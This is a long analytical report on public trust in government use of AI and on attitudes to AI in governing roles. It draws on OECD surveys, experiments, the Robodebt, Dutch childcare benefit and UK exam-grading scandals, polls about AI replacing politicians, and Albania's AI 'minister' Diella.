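People can have strong views of an institution without having a view of the software it uses, as Canada's system for visitor visas shows. The immigration department uses a model to sort applications by complexity and to find some applicants eligible automatically, while officers make every refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's published assessment of the system with 3,227 posts from immigration forums on Reddit. The assessment describes audit trails and a model that is easy to interpret, and rates the effect on people's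 rights as "little to no impact". Applicants wrote about vague refusal letters, waits of nine months or more and relatives who could not visit, but rarely mentioned an algorithm. Only about 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas, and applicants with problems probably post more than others, so the forums are a poor guide to general opinion.

### What people expect of government AI

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people in its member countries to rate from 0 to 10 their confidence in six good outcomes that government agencies might achieve with AI. It counted a rating of 6 or more as confident. The table gives the average results from the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026).

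| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were thus more confident in the results of decisions made with AI (the output, in research on legitimacy) than in how agencies would make those decisions (the throughput).

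On average, 35% of respondents were confident about none of the six outcomes, and 22% were confident about five or six. The OECD calls the first group "very skeptical", but it includes people who have not made up their minds as well as people who expect government AI to go badly. Someone who answered "don't know" or chose the midpoint every time would count as confident about none, and these two responses made up about a quarter of the answers on each outcome.

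An agency's use of AI may reduce confidence in how it handles data. While 52% of respondents thought that a public agency would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect it from unauthorised access or misuse. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the second question also covers theft by outsiders.

### Why trust matters within countries but not between them

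People who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries where more people trust the government are not consistently more optimistic. Both can be true if something other than trust also affects optimism across a whole country.

| | Trust the government | Optimists among those who trust it | Optimists among those who don't | Optimists overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
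| Country A | 70% | 45% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Country B | 40% | 60% | 35% | 45% |

In both countries, people who trust the government are 25 percentage points more likely to be optimistic than those who don't. Country B has less trust but more optimism, because some other influence makes everyone there 15 points more likely to be optimistic.

The OECD suggests that this influence could be people's experience of digital services or a culture that welcomes new technology, but it did not test either. Experience of digital services cannot be the whole explanation. Estonia is well known for putting its public services online, yet more than 40% of people there have low confidence in government AI, as in Norway and Latvia. People satisfied with their officials may also see less to gain from replacing them.

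Trust may explain little of the difference in public support for AI between Britain and Japan. For *Support for AI in Public Administration*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed both countries in November 2024 and analysed complete answers from 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents. Support for AI in simple administrative tasks averaged 2.72 out of 5 in Britain and 3.08 in Japan. For complex tasks, it averaged 2.23 in Britain and 2.75 in Japan. Only the Japanese average for simple tasks was above the midpoint.

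In Britain, each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.134 more points of support for AI in simple tasks. Japanese respondents trusted their government 0.51 points more on average than British respondents did. At the British rate, that would account for about 0.07 points of the 0.36-point gap in support between the two countries, or a fifth. For complex tasks, the same calculation accounts for only a tenth of the gap.

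Trust also mattered less once Pickering and colleagues accounted for people's views on AI. The British figure fell from 0.134 to 0.063, and for complex tasks trust no longer had a statistically significant effect in Britain. The strongest predictor was the belief that AI has many beneficial uses. Trust in government may lead people to believe in these benefits, in which case the smaller figure understates its importance. Or generally hopeful people may be more positive about both government and AI. Surveying people only once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

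Confidence in a government's ability to handle particular tasks may matter more than general trust in it. In the OECD survey, people who thought their government would regulate new technologies appropriately were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. This was the largest effect of any opinion about government that the OECD measured. Part of it comes from the wording, because the question about regulation gave AI as its example. However, people who expected their country to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which has little to do with AI, were also confident about 0.39 more outcomes on average, so some people apparently expect their government to handle most difficult things well.

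### Who should answer for a decision, and to whom

Trust in an institution may also depend on whether someone has to answer for its mistakes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, asked 978 people in China to imagine that they were about to receive a welfare payment that an AI system had calculated and staff had confirmed. The researchers varied who had to explain any errors (the AI system, the company that developed it or the officials who operated it) and who could demand the explanation (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated how fair, acceptable and trustworthy each was.

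Participants gave the highest ratings when officials had to give the explanation and the lowest when the AI system did. They preferred that citizens demand the explanation, and rated experts lowest in that role. The researchers had expected experts to rate higher than citizens because experts understand the technology. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government and as sharing its concern for efficiency.

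Officials scored only about 0.15 standard deviations above developers, and citizens' lead over experts was even smaller. Staff confirmed the payment in every version, so participants may have seen the officials as the actual decision-makers. The study also excluded 694 of the 1,672 people recruited, mostly for failing an attention check. Those who remained reported high trust in both the government and AI, so the result is weak evidence about a public that distrusts its officials.

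People seem to care more about accountability when a decision goes against them. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* reports three survey experiments with 1,135 participants in China, in which accountability mattered most to the legitimacy of AI decisions that hurt people, while effectiveness mattered more when the decisions benefited them. An agency that surveys only successful claimants could therefore underestimate how much people care about who answers for its decisions.

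People who want officials to be accountable may still blame the government less when AI is involved. In another survey experiment, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the authorities less for an administrative error when AI had made or helped make the decision than when a person had made it alone. Authorities therefore have a reason to mention their use of AI after a mistake, even if they would rather not mention it in a refusal letter.

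### Faster service and a weaker sense of control

An institution can gain trust by using AI well and still leave people feeling that they have less control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, treat government AI as a form of delegation, in which one party hands a task to another that it cannot fully supervise. They argue that this creates three risks: nobody may be able to assess how the system decides, the state may become unable to work without it, and people may have no effective way to contest its decisions.

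In one experiment, 1,198 British participants read about tax administration, welfare applications and the assessment of defendants for bail. For each subject, they saw one of five descriptions: human officials doing the work slowly and with occasional mistakes, an AI doing it quickly and cheaply, or the same AI with an added paragraph about one of three risks. After each description, they answered questions about trust in government and whether the country and its people were losing control over important decisions.

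Reading about the efficient AI rather than human officials raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, and the feeling of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description mentioned one of the risks, that feeling rose to around 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. About 45% of people wanted the state to use more AI after reading about human officials, compared with 23% after reading about the efficient AI. After reading about a risk, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less.

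Wuttke and colleagues use "failure by success" to describe the danger that governments adopt AI because it works, then lose public support as people learn what they have given up. Their experiment supports part of this account by showing that people can value faster service and feel a loss of control at the same time, but it did not track people's opinions as the use of AI spread.

The descriptions also differed in ways other than who did the work. The human officials were slow, so trust may have risen because tax refunds came quickly, which would have raised trust in human officials too. The paragraphs about risks described problems that had already occurred. In the tax example, the AI had made systematic errors that no remaining expert could explain, or had been accused of favouring the wealthy. Some participants may have been reacting to a badly run tax office rather than to AI, and the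 experiment included no badly run office staffed by humans for comparison.

### Whether people get used to algorithms

In the OECD survey, about 30% of people who said they could explain AI to others were confident about five or six of the outcomes, compared with about 20% of those with only a general idea of it and 10% of those least familiar with it. This fits the argument, often made by people who like technology, that the public will accept algorithms once it is used to them. But people who already like AI also have more reason to learn about it, so to find out whether experience changes attitudes, researchers have to assign that experience at random.

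Two political scientists began a field experiment in February 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. They hired American workers on Mechanical Turk and surveyed them three times.

1. In the first survey, workers said whether they would support using a predictive algorithm instead of a human for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. They then heard about two further jobs, one paying one dollar and the other three. The description of the better-paid job said it suited people who were "good at seeing the bigger picture".
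2. Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got and who had decided. Chance determined both the job and whether the decider was an algorithm or a named member of staff. The work was in fact the same for everyone. Workers read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. For some, nearly all the comments were about the benefits of AI, for others they were about its dangers, and for the rest they were about fashion.
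3. Four to seven days after the job, what seemed to be a different employer asked the same policy questions again. By then, 1,502 workers had completed all the stages.

Being assigned a job by an algorithm did not change workers' views on using algorithms in public policy, whether or not they got the job they wanted. The largest estimate of the effect was 0.010 on the researchers' scale, and the margin of error excludes effects above about 0.025. Reading positive comments about AI had a larger effect, about 0.044.

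Almost three-quarters of the workers assigned by the algorithm later correctly identified it as the decision-maker. As a group, those it assigned were less satisfied with their assignment than workers assigned by a person, and put less effort into the job. But workers made similar complaints about the algorithm and the person. One wrote that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally", and another that "Danielle has no idea who I am".

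Reading about AI changed workers' attitudes, and the change was still measurable days later. Workers who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely than those who had read about fashion to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Those who had read about its dangers were 8 points less likely. Workers who began as sceptics also became more favourable after reading positive comments, so people were not just accepting evidence that fitted their existing views. Negative information affected workers who had started out in favour of AI but had little effect on the sceptics.

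Accuracy was the most persuasive benefit, chosen by 26% of those who had read positive comments. Only 7% chose the argument that AI is more consistent than humans, who get tired and emotional. Among those who had read negative comments, about a quarter were most persuaded by the danger of racial discrimination, and nearly as many by the problem of using data about groups to judge individuals.

Information did little to change attitudes toward the decisions that people most opposed handing to AI, such as granting parole and issuing restraining orders. This fits the finding that many people think a machine should not make some decisions, however well it performs.

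The experiment counts against the simplest form of the claim that people will get used to algorithms. So does the June 2026 survey of American job seekers, who valued human involvement about equally whether or not an AI had evaluated them before. But participants in the field experiment experienced only one decision, about a difference of two dollars. Years of accurate benefit decisions might change attitudes where one job assignment did not, especially if people saw a connection between the algorithm they had experienced and the one they were asked about. A job on Mechanical Turk has no obvious bearing on parole. A closer test would be to randomly assign visa or permit applications to an official or an algorithm, and later ask applicants what they thought of using algorithms for those decisions.

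The evidence on the effect of information also has limits. The researchers measured the effect for about a week, and a third of the workers they first surveyed did not finish. The workers also read mostly one-sided comments, whereas the public hears from governments, companies and critics at once.

### Three collapses of acceptance

People also learn about algorithms from news of their failures. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. It disproportionately flagged families with dual nationality or a migrant background, and the OECD reports that the government wrongly accused 26,000 families. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

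Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, demanded that people repay welfare benefits they had supposedly received in error. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13. The system would spread her 26,000 dollars across all 26 fortnights, giving 1,000 dollars for each, including those when she earned nothing. It would then bill her for some of the benefits she had been entitled to.

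Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. A royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and revealed that officials had gone ahead with it despite knowing it was unlawful. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, its findings on six people the inquiry had referred to it. The report found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four.

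The Australian government has agreed to about 2.4 billion dollars in redress for robodebt, including 1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts. The scheme was supposed to recover 1.7 billion. The Federal Court approved the latest payment, of 475 million dollars, on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The scheme affected far more people than that, and this remedy, like an appeal, depends on people coming forward.

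The British case ended much faster. In 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to help set the grades that decide university places. It adjusted teachers' assessments partly according to earlier pupils' results at the same school, so a strong pupil could lose a grade because of how others had done. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm within days and used the teachers' assessments instead.

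The three failures had different causes. The Dutch algorithm singled out particular groups. The British one applied a statistical rule that many people thought unfair to individuals, even if it kept national results steady. Robodebt's calculation was simple enough for a clerk to do by hand, and the main fault lay with the officials who used it and ignored the law, which a better algorithm would not have fixed.

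The British outcry probably came so quickly because pupils across the country received their grades on the same day and could compare them with their teachers' assessments. The Dutch and Australian authorities accused people one at a time, and each person had to disprove the debt or accusation without knowing how many others were in the same position. Some Australians paid debts they did not owe, and for several years their payments would have looked like acceptance in the government's records.

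### Attitudes over time

Confidence in a government can recover after a scandal. In 2025, two years after the royal commission's report, 54% of Australians expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately. That share had risen by at least five points since 2023, and so had the share who expected agencies to use their data only for legitimate purposes. The OECD's figures cannot show whether the inquiry and the compensation helped. They also predate the Ombudsman's criticism of the home care algorithm in October 2026.

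Average opinion across the OECD has changed little. The share of people who expect appropriate regulation of new technologies was 42% in 2025, about the same as in 2023. Confidence that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes has also been stable on average in the 18 countries that the OECD has surveyed three times since 2021. However, it rose from 30% to 44% in Japan and fell by at least five points in Colombia, Estonia and Greece.

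These questions are about governments in general. The OECD first asked about government use of AI in 2025, so its survey cannot yet show whether opinion on this use is changing. The meta-analysis by Li, Lai and Wang found that acceptance of AI rose slowly with year of publication, but most of the uses in its experiments were outside government. People may come to think better of AI's abilities without becoming more confident that their government will use it fairly.

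Young people are less sceptical than older people, which is a weak reason to expect acceptance to grow. In the OECD survey, 24% of people aged 18 to 29 were confident about none of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. If young people keep their views, scepticism will decline as they replace older generations. But they may grow more doubtful with age, and the share of very positive people was about the same in every age group.

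Politics could interrupt any gradual trend. In the field experiment of February 2023, Democratic and Republican workers did not differ significantly in their views on using AI in public policy, and the researchers think this partly explains why information could change people's minds. They warn that this openness may not last if the parties take opposing sides, as they did on climate change and vaccination. Some divisions already exist. In Bansak and Paulson's 2022 survey, Republicans preferred human judges to algorithms by a wider margin than Democrats did. In Britain in November 2024, by contrast, people on the right supported AI in public administration more than people on the left did. The two ends of the political scale differed by about half a point out of five.

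## What people say about AI in governing roles

A governing role is a position with power to make, apply or enforce rules that bind the public. The systems that sort visa applications or calculate welfare payments help to apply rules that politicians made. Pollsters have also asked about a larger role, in which an AI would help to make the rules. Their questions cover four possibilities:

- The AI advises politicians, who still make every decision.
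- The AI shares decisions with politicians, for example by proposing a budget that they then pass.
- The AI takes the place of some or most politicians.
- The AI sets the basic rules, such as which rights people have.

People are generally more willing to let an AI advise than decide. But pollsters have worded their questions so differently that the share in favour of giving AI power ranges from under 4% to 51%.

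### The polls side by side

IE University in Spain carried out the two earliest polls, published as *European Tech Insights 2019* and *European Tech Insights 2021*. *Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) reports British and Japanese opinion about AI in parliament. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes an American poll sponsored by the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, runs Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which people from many countries answer questions about AI and vote on each other's views.

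| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | What the AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IE University | January 2019; 2,576 adults in eight European countries | "make important decisions about the running of the country" | 25% in favour |
| IE University | January 2021; 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the US | Take some seats in the national parliament, with access to people's data "to maximise your interests" | 51% of Europeans in favour |
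| Pickering and colleagues | November 2024; 990 British and 2,117 Japanese adults | "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | Average support 2.12 out of 5 in Britain, 2.48 in Japan |
| Pickering and colleagues | The same | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 in Britain, 2.21 in Japan |
| Rasmussen Reports | 31 October to 2 November 2025; 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39 | Take power from most lawmakers and "control the majority of public policy decisions" | 41% in favour |
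| Rasmussen Reports | The same | Determine the rights of individuals and families | 36% in favour |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 2026; 1,103 people in 69 countries | Decide community matters on people's behalf | 3.7% chose this |

The survey by Pickering and colleagues measured support on a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), and every average was below the midpoint. Almost half of British respondents chose 1 even for AI that only advises members of parliament, and nearly four in five chose it for AI that makes members' decisions for them.

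### How wording changes the answer

IE University's 2019 question asked about "important decisions" and did not mention politicians. The phrase could cover anything from scheduling railway repairs to going to war, and respondents had to guess whether a minister would need to agree. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* nevertheless reported that a quarter of people would prefer AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians", and the university's own summary made much the same claim. The 25% figure is also puzzling, because support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands, only Portugal was below 25%, and a simple average of the eight countries is 29%.

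The 2021 question combined three proposals: reducing the number of members of parliament, giving the empty seats to an algorithm, and having that algorithm work for the respondent's own interests. People who only wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes, as did people who liked having a representative devoted to them, though an algorithm that served everyone would have to put some people's interests before others'. The published answers did not include "don't know". IE University then announced in a press release that half of Europeans wanted to "replace national MPs with robots".

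Another result from the same survey suggests that many of these people were not expressing confidence in AI. When told that AI is often more accurate than humans and asked who should decide on their own welfare payments, only 30% of Europeans chose the AI. At least 21% therefore wanted an algorithm in parliament but a human deciding their welfare payments.

The American poll gave respondents a reason to say yes before asking for their views. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), which gives the full wording, respondents first read that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. The question about rights began by mentioning dissatisfaction with the Constitution and the Supreme Court. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question about policy without its introduction and told readers that the AI would be able to run the government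 more efficiently, a claim that was not in the question. Rasmussen published only one version of each question, so nobody can tell how much the introductions added to support.

Support also varied little with how much power the AI would get. Among respondents, 41% would let it control most policy, 36% would let it determine people's rights, and 35% would give it command of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. One might expect larger differences if respondents had weighed each proposal separately.

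Results from the same country can differ even more. In the 2021 survey, 46% of Germans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but in a representative German survey published in 2023, only about 15% favoured using AI in political decisions. In Britain, 31% favoured the algorithm in 2021, but by late 2024 almost 80% completely rejected AI taking decisions for politicians. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, especially after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the questions and answer options also changed, and no pollster asked the same question throughout. Randomly assigning each wording to half of a sample would show how much of the difference comes from the question.

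Another American poll offered different options and got a very different result. In June 2026, The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) asked registered voters whether AI should always be a tool under human control or whether advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights. Of those voters, 77% chose the first option and 11% chose the second. Neither option suited a voter who wanted an AI to set policy without having any rights of its own.

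### Thinking AI could decide better without wanting it to decide

The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that slightly more people in each round of the Global Dialogues between March and August 2025 agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In 2026, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. But when the organisation asked participants how they would most like community decisions to be handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. If the same people answered both questions, about nine in ten of those who thought AI could do better than their representatives still did not want it to decide.

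About 12% of participants wanted either a human or an AI to decide for them, with 8.4% choosing a human. Roughly three in ten of that 12% chose the AI, which is not far from the 36.6% who rated AI above their representatives. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

The two questions therefore measure different things. The first asks only whether AI or politicians could decide better, and many participants may not rate politicians highly. The second asks who should decide, and lets participants choose to decide for themselves. People can take part in a community decision by going to a meeting, but they can hardly do that for a national budget. The 3.7% might have been higher if the question had been about a matter that people already leave to representatives.

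The organisation also asked participants to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The second view seems to conflict with that of the 36.6% who thought AI could do better than politicians, but as few as 2.4% of participants need hold both, since the two figures add up to 102.4%. Nearly everyone in the 36.6% may be willing to let AI make rules in some circumstances, but the published totals do not show whether this is so.

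Greater accuracy may have failed to persuade most participants because their objection was about who bears the consequences. One of the most widely endorsed explanations, with agreement from at least 45% of every demographic group, was that humans should decide because the decision affects them and not the AI. A better record would not answer this objection, and in the experiments on medical decisions it did not raise the standing of the doctor or the computer.

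Participants were less willing to use AI the more it took over their own part in politics. About 31% were comfortable with AI generating their arguments, 27% with AI representing those arguments, and under 10% with AI attending a meeting in their place. While 38% said that people should use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new rules. Participants liked getting help from AI and often preferred it to help from a person. For decisions about spending local taxes, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from a person.

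These figures come from 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, whom the Collective Intelligence Project recruited through Prolific. Participants need reliable internet access, 67% are under 35, and many live in cities. The organisation warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll, although its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the samples for earlier rounds as globally representative. Older people tend to be more sceptical of AI in government, so the general public would probably be even less willing than these participants to let an AI decide.

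The index also reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. While 55% trusted chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Questions about governing that refer only to "an AI" leave out who would build, run and update it. A respondent who imagines a neutral machine might answer differently if the pollster named the company that owned it.

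### Experiments on budgets, wind farms and public discussion

The April 2019 experiment on the European Union's budget compared politicians deciding alone with two arrangements that involved an algorithm. The table shows how much the 572 participants' ratings, on five-point scales, rose or fell under each arrangement.

| What participants rated | Politicians pass the algorithm's proposal | Algorithm decides alone |
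|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part and have influence | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Whether the budget would achieve its goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the budget | +0.03 | −0.35 |

All the differences in the last column were statistically significant, but only the first in the middle column was. Participants rated citizens' influence at only 1.90 out of 5 when politicians set the budget, and lower still when an algorithm was involved. Giving elected politicians the final say therefore preserved the perceived fairness of the process but did not fully reassure people about their own influence. The researchers had expected the algorithm to score better than politicians on results, but it scored worse.

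Participants may not have taken "the algorithm decides" quite literally. Those who read about the algorithm alone still rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5 on average, perhaps because they assumed that politicians chose its goals. The participants were volunteers, most of them with higher education, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of each arrangement than about how many people accept it.

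Two of the same researchers later tested a more realistic use of AI, helping to choose land for wind turbines. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) based their description of the AI on a German pilot project that combines technical, ecological and social data to identify sites. They asked 1,205 German citizens to judge decisions that politicians made with or without the AI's support. They submitted the article in January 2024, so the fieldwork is older than the publication date suggests.

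Participants thought they had slightly more say when politicians decided without AI. Lünich and colleagues detected no difference in the perceived fairness of the process or the quality of its results, though one may exist. The budget experiment showed broadly the same pattern.

The researchers also tested whether an emergency makes people more willing to involve AI. Some participants read a text that presented the energy supply as a matter of national security after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The text did not significantly change how they judged support from AI. This suggests that governments cannot easily win acceptance for AI by appealing to a crisis, at least when the AI only plays a supporting role.

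An AI could instead help citizens reach a decision together through deliberation, an organised discussion in which they hear arguments and consider a policy, as in a citizens' assembly. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in February 2025, with quotas to match the German population. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running such a discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts and recruiting a balanced group, with three randomly assigned to an AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in joining and rated the discussion, including whether people like them would find it hard to be heard.

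Respondents were less interested in joining a discussion when an AI did the work of running it, and expected the discussion to be worse. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the AI penalty. It was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI or attributed human qualities to it, and larger among those who worried about its risks. The two researchers warn of a new divide in participation between people who like AI and people who do not. Organisers who used AI to reach more people could end up with a group unusually favourable to technology, which would be poorly suited to judging AI policy.

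In the 2026 Global Dialogue, by contrast, 77.2% of participants said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what the decision would mean for their household. Here the AI informs people before the discussion rather than running it. But the question included no human alternative. A report from a council official might have been just as attractive, in which case the result shows a desire for information more than a liking for AI.

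### Why some people say yes

Sponsors of these polls usually attribute support for AI to distrust of politicians. IE University's researchers wrote in 2019 that this support was probably related to growing mistrust of governments. In 2021 the academic director of the centre that ran the survey pointed to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute said that young Americans think existing institutions are too broken for an AI to make things worse. These interpretations are plausible, but none of the three polls tested them by comparing respondents who trust politicians with those who do not.

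Pickering and colleagues did make this comparison and found the opposite in Japan, where people who trusted the government more were more favourable to AI taking decisions for politicians. The effect was small, at 0.05 points of support for each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale, or 0.3 from the lowest trust to the highest. They found no significant relationship in Britain. In both countries, people who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI as an adviser. Pickering and colleagues also report that a 2023 study by König in Germany found scepticism about AI in politics among people with populist views, who tend to distrust political elites.

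The American poll's results by political leaning do not fully fit the explanation either. A press release from the Heartland Institute (2025) reported that 55% of conservatives under 40 would let an AI control most policy, compared with 41% of all young voters. If unhappiness with the people in power were the main cause, one would expect conservatives to be less enthusiastic than others, since a Republican was president at the time, though they may distrust Congress or federal agencies whoever is president.

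Distrust of government could still lead people to either reject or welcome an AI, depending on whether they imagine the government running it or losing power to it. The British and Japanese questions suggested an AI doing politicians' work for them, while the American one set the AI against lawmakers. A pollster could test this by asking the same people about both kinds of AI.

Another possible motive is a wish for government without political conflict. Some people may see parties, bargaining and speeches as obstacles to solutions that a competent administrator could find. König's results support this, since people who valued efficient results more than discussion and inclusion were more open to AI in politics. In the 2026 Global Dialogue, 33.0% of participants preferred an AI that quickly applied existing rules over a longer meeting in person, but this doesn't show who they think should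 write the rules.

An AI would not remove the conflict, because someone would still have to choose its goals. The text in the budget experiment promised the best possible results from all available data, but did not specify what would make one budget better than another. A farmer and a scientist could both approve of that promise, each expecting more money.

Kendal described the American result as a sign of an "AI strong man mentality", which would mean that people want one powerful decider, but European evidence gives this little support. In the 2021 IE University survey in which 51% favoured an algorithm in parliament, Europeans ranked ending corruption first and electing a strong leader last among the things that would do most to restore belief in democracy. An algorithm may have appealed to some of them because nobody can bribe it, but the university did not ask about that.

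People may also say yes because their answer has no consequences. No respondent expected the poll to put an AI in charge of parliament, and nobody had to name the company that would run it, say how to remove it, or accept a decision that went against them. When British participants in the experiment on tax, welfare and bail read about a particular failure of government AI, most wanted the state to use less of it. Support in polls may also fall when people learn about particular failures.

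People can also use a dramatic question to express irritation with politicians, as they do with a protest vote. In the Rasmussen poll, 40% of respondents aged 18 to 24 would give an AI control of the world's armies, one of the highest shares of any age group. They may mean it, or they may be answering a provocative question in kind. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024 reveals fears of AI manipulation in elections* (2024) reports that 34% of Europeans under 35 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. Yet in IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. Some young people may have changed their minds, or a boss may be easier to picture than an app that votes.

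Survey respondents give up nothing by rejecting an AI ruler, so the large majorities against one are not firm predictions of what people would accept. People who say they would never accept an AI's rules might do so if the rules were introduced gradually and worked well, while supporters might object to the first rule that hurt them. An actual election with an AI on the ballot would be a better test, because voting for the AI would mean giving up the chance to choose someone else.

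## AI systems that have been given public roles

The polls asked people to imagine an AI with political power, but Albania and the United Arab Emirates have given AI systems official positions. A few candidates have also run for office promising to let an AI decide for them. An official title shows little about a system's authority, which depends on what the system can decide, whether anyone can overrule it and who answers for the result.

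### Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an AI-generated character. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature* (2025), Rama promised that Diella would decide all public tenders and make them "100 per cent corruption-free". Albania ranked 80th of 180 countries in Transparency International's corruption index, and the mayor of Tirana, the capital, was in pretrial detention on suspicion of corruption in awarding public contracts.

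Diella had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, since January 2025. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (October 2025) reported no evidence that the system decided anything. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, called it "just a chatbot". The government had published nothing about the system's code, training data or human supervision. More than a year after the appointment, Diella presented a plan for centralised procurement in a video. The script, quoted in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, described Diella's job as contributing to procurement reform, a much smaller role than taking every decision on tenders.

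Prime Minister Rama was formally responsible for Diella from the start. President Bajram Begaj's decree gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister" and did not list Diella among the ministers. The decree settled which politician would answer for the project, but not who would be legally liable if the software wronged a bidder. In December 2025 the Albanian Helsinki Committee (KShH), a human rights organisation, and the Albanian research centre SCiDEV examined the country's rules on AI and found technical guidance but no clear legal duties, and no mechanisms for oversight or responsibility (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025).

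Parliament met on 18 September to debate the government's programme. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave some of his speaking time to a video of the avatar. The script had it complain that being called unconstitutional "has hurt me". Opposition members shouted, banged on their desks and walked out, and the debate ended within minutes. Dnews' *Αλβανία* reports that Gazment Bardhi, who leads the Democratic Party's group in parliament, threw a copy of the constitution at Rama. The government still won approval, with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

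The vote and the walkout are weak evidence of what Albanians thought of an AI minister. Members voted on the whole government, and Rama's Socialist Party had a majority. The opposition also disputed the result of the May election, so it had another reason to protest. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar was a distraction that drew the opposition into arguing about Diella instead of challenging the government's programme.

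### The agency and the actor behind the avatar

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which built Diella and runs e-Albania and the state's IT systems, soon came under investigation over tenders. In December 2025, a special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

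Prosecutors accuse the agency's former director and her deputy of favouring certain companies by setting unlawful criteria for tenders. They also accuse two other men of intimidating rival bidders into withdrawing their appeals. Prosecutors have seized assets worth 40 million euros from five defendants, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* reports that Rama has defended the agency by arguing that its digital services ended queues at public offices and cut costs.

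An incorruptible program would not necessarily have prevented what the prosecutors allege. If officials write a tender so that only firms that have already built two data centres for the state can bid, and only one firm has, a program that scores the bids correctly will choose that firm. It also would not help a rival whose staff gave up an appeal because someone threatened them. Software could flag tenders that attract a single bidder, but an official would still have to act on the warning. The promise of clean tenders therefore depended on the honesty of the people who wrote the rules and received the warnings.

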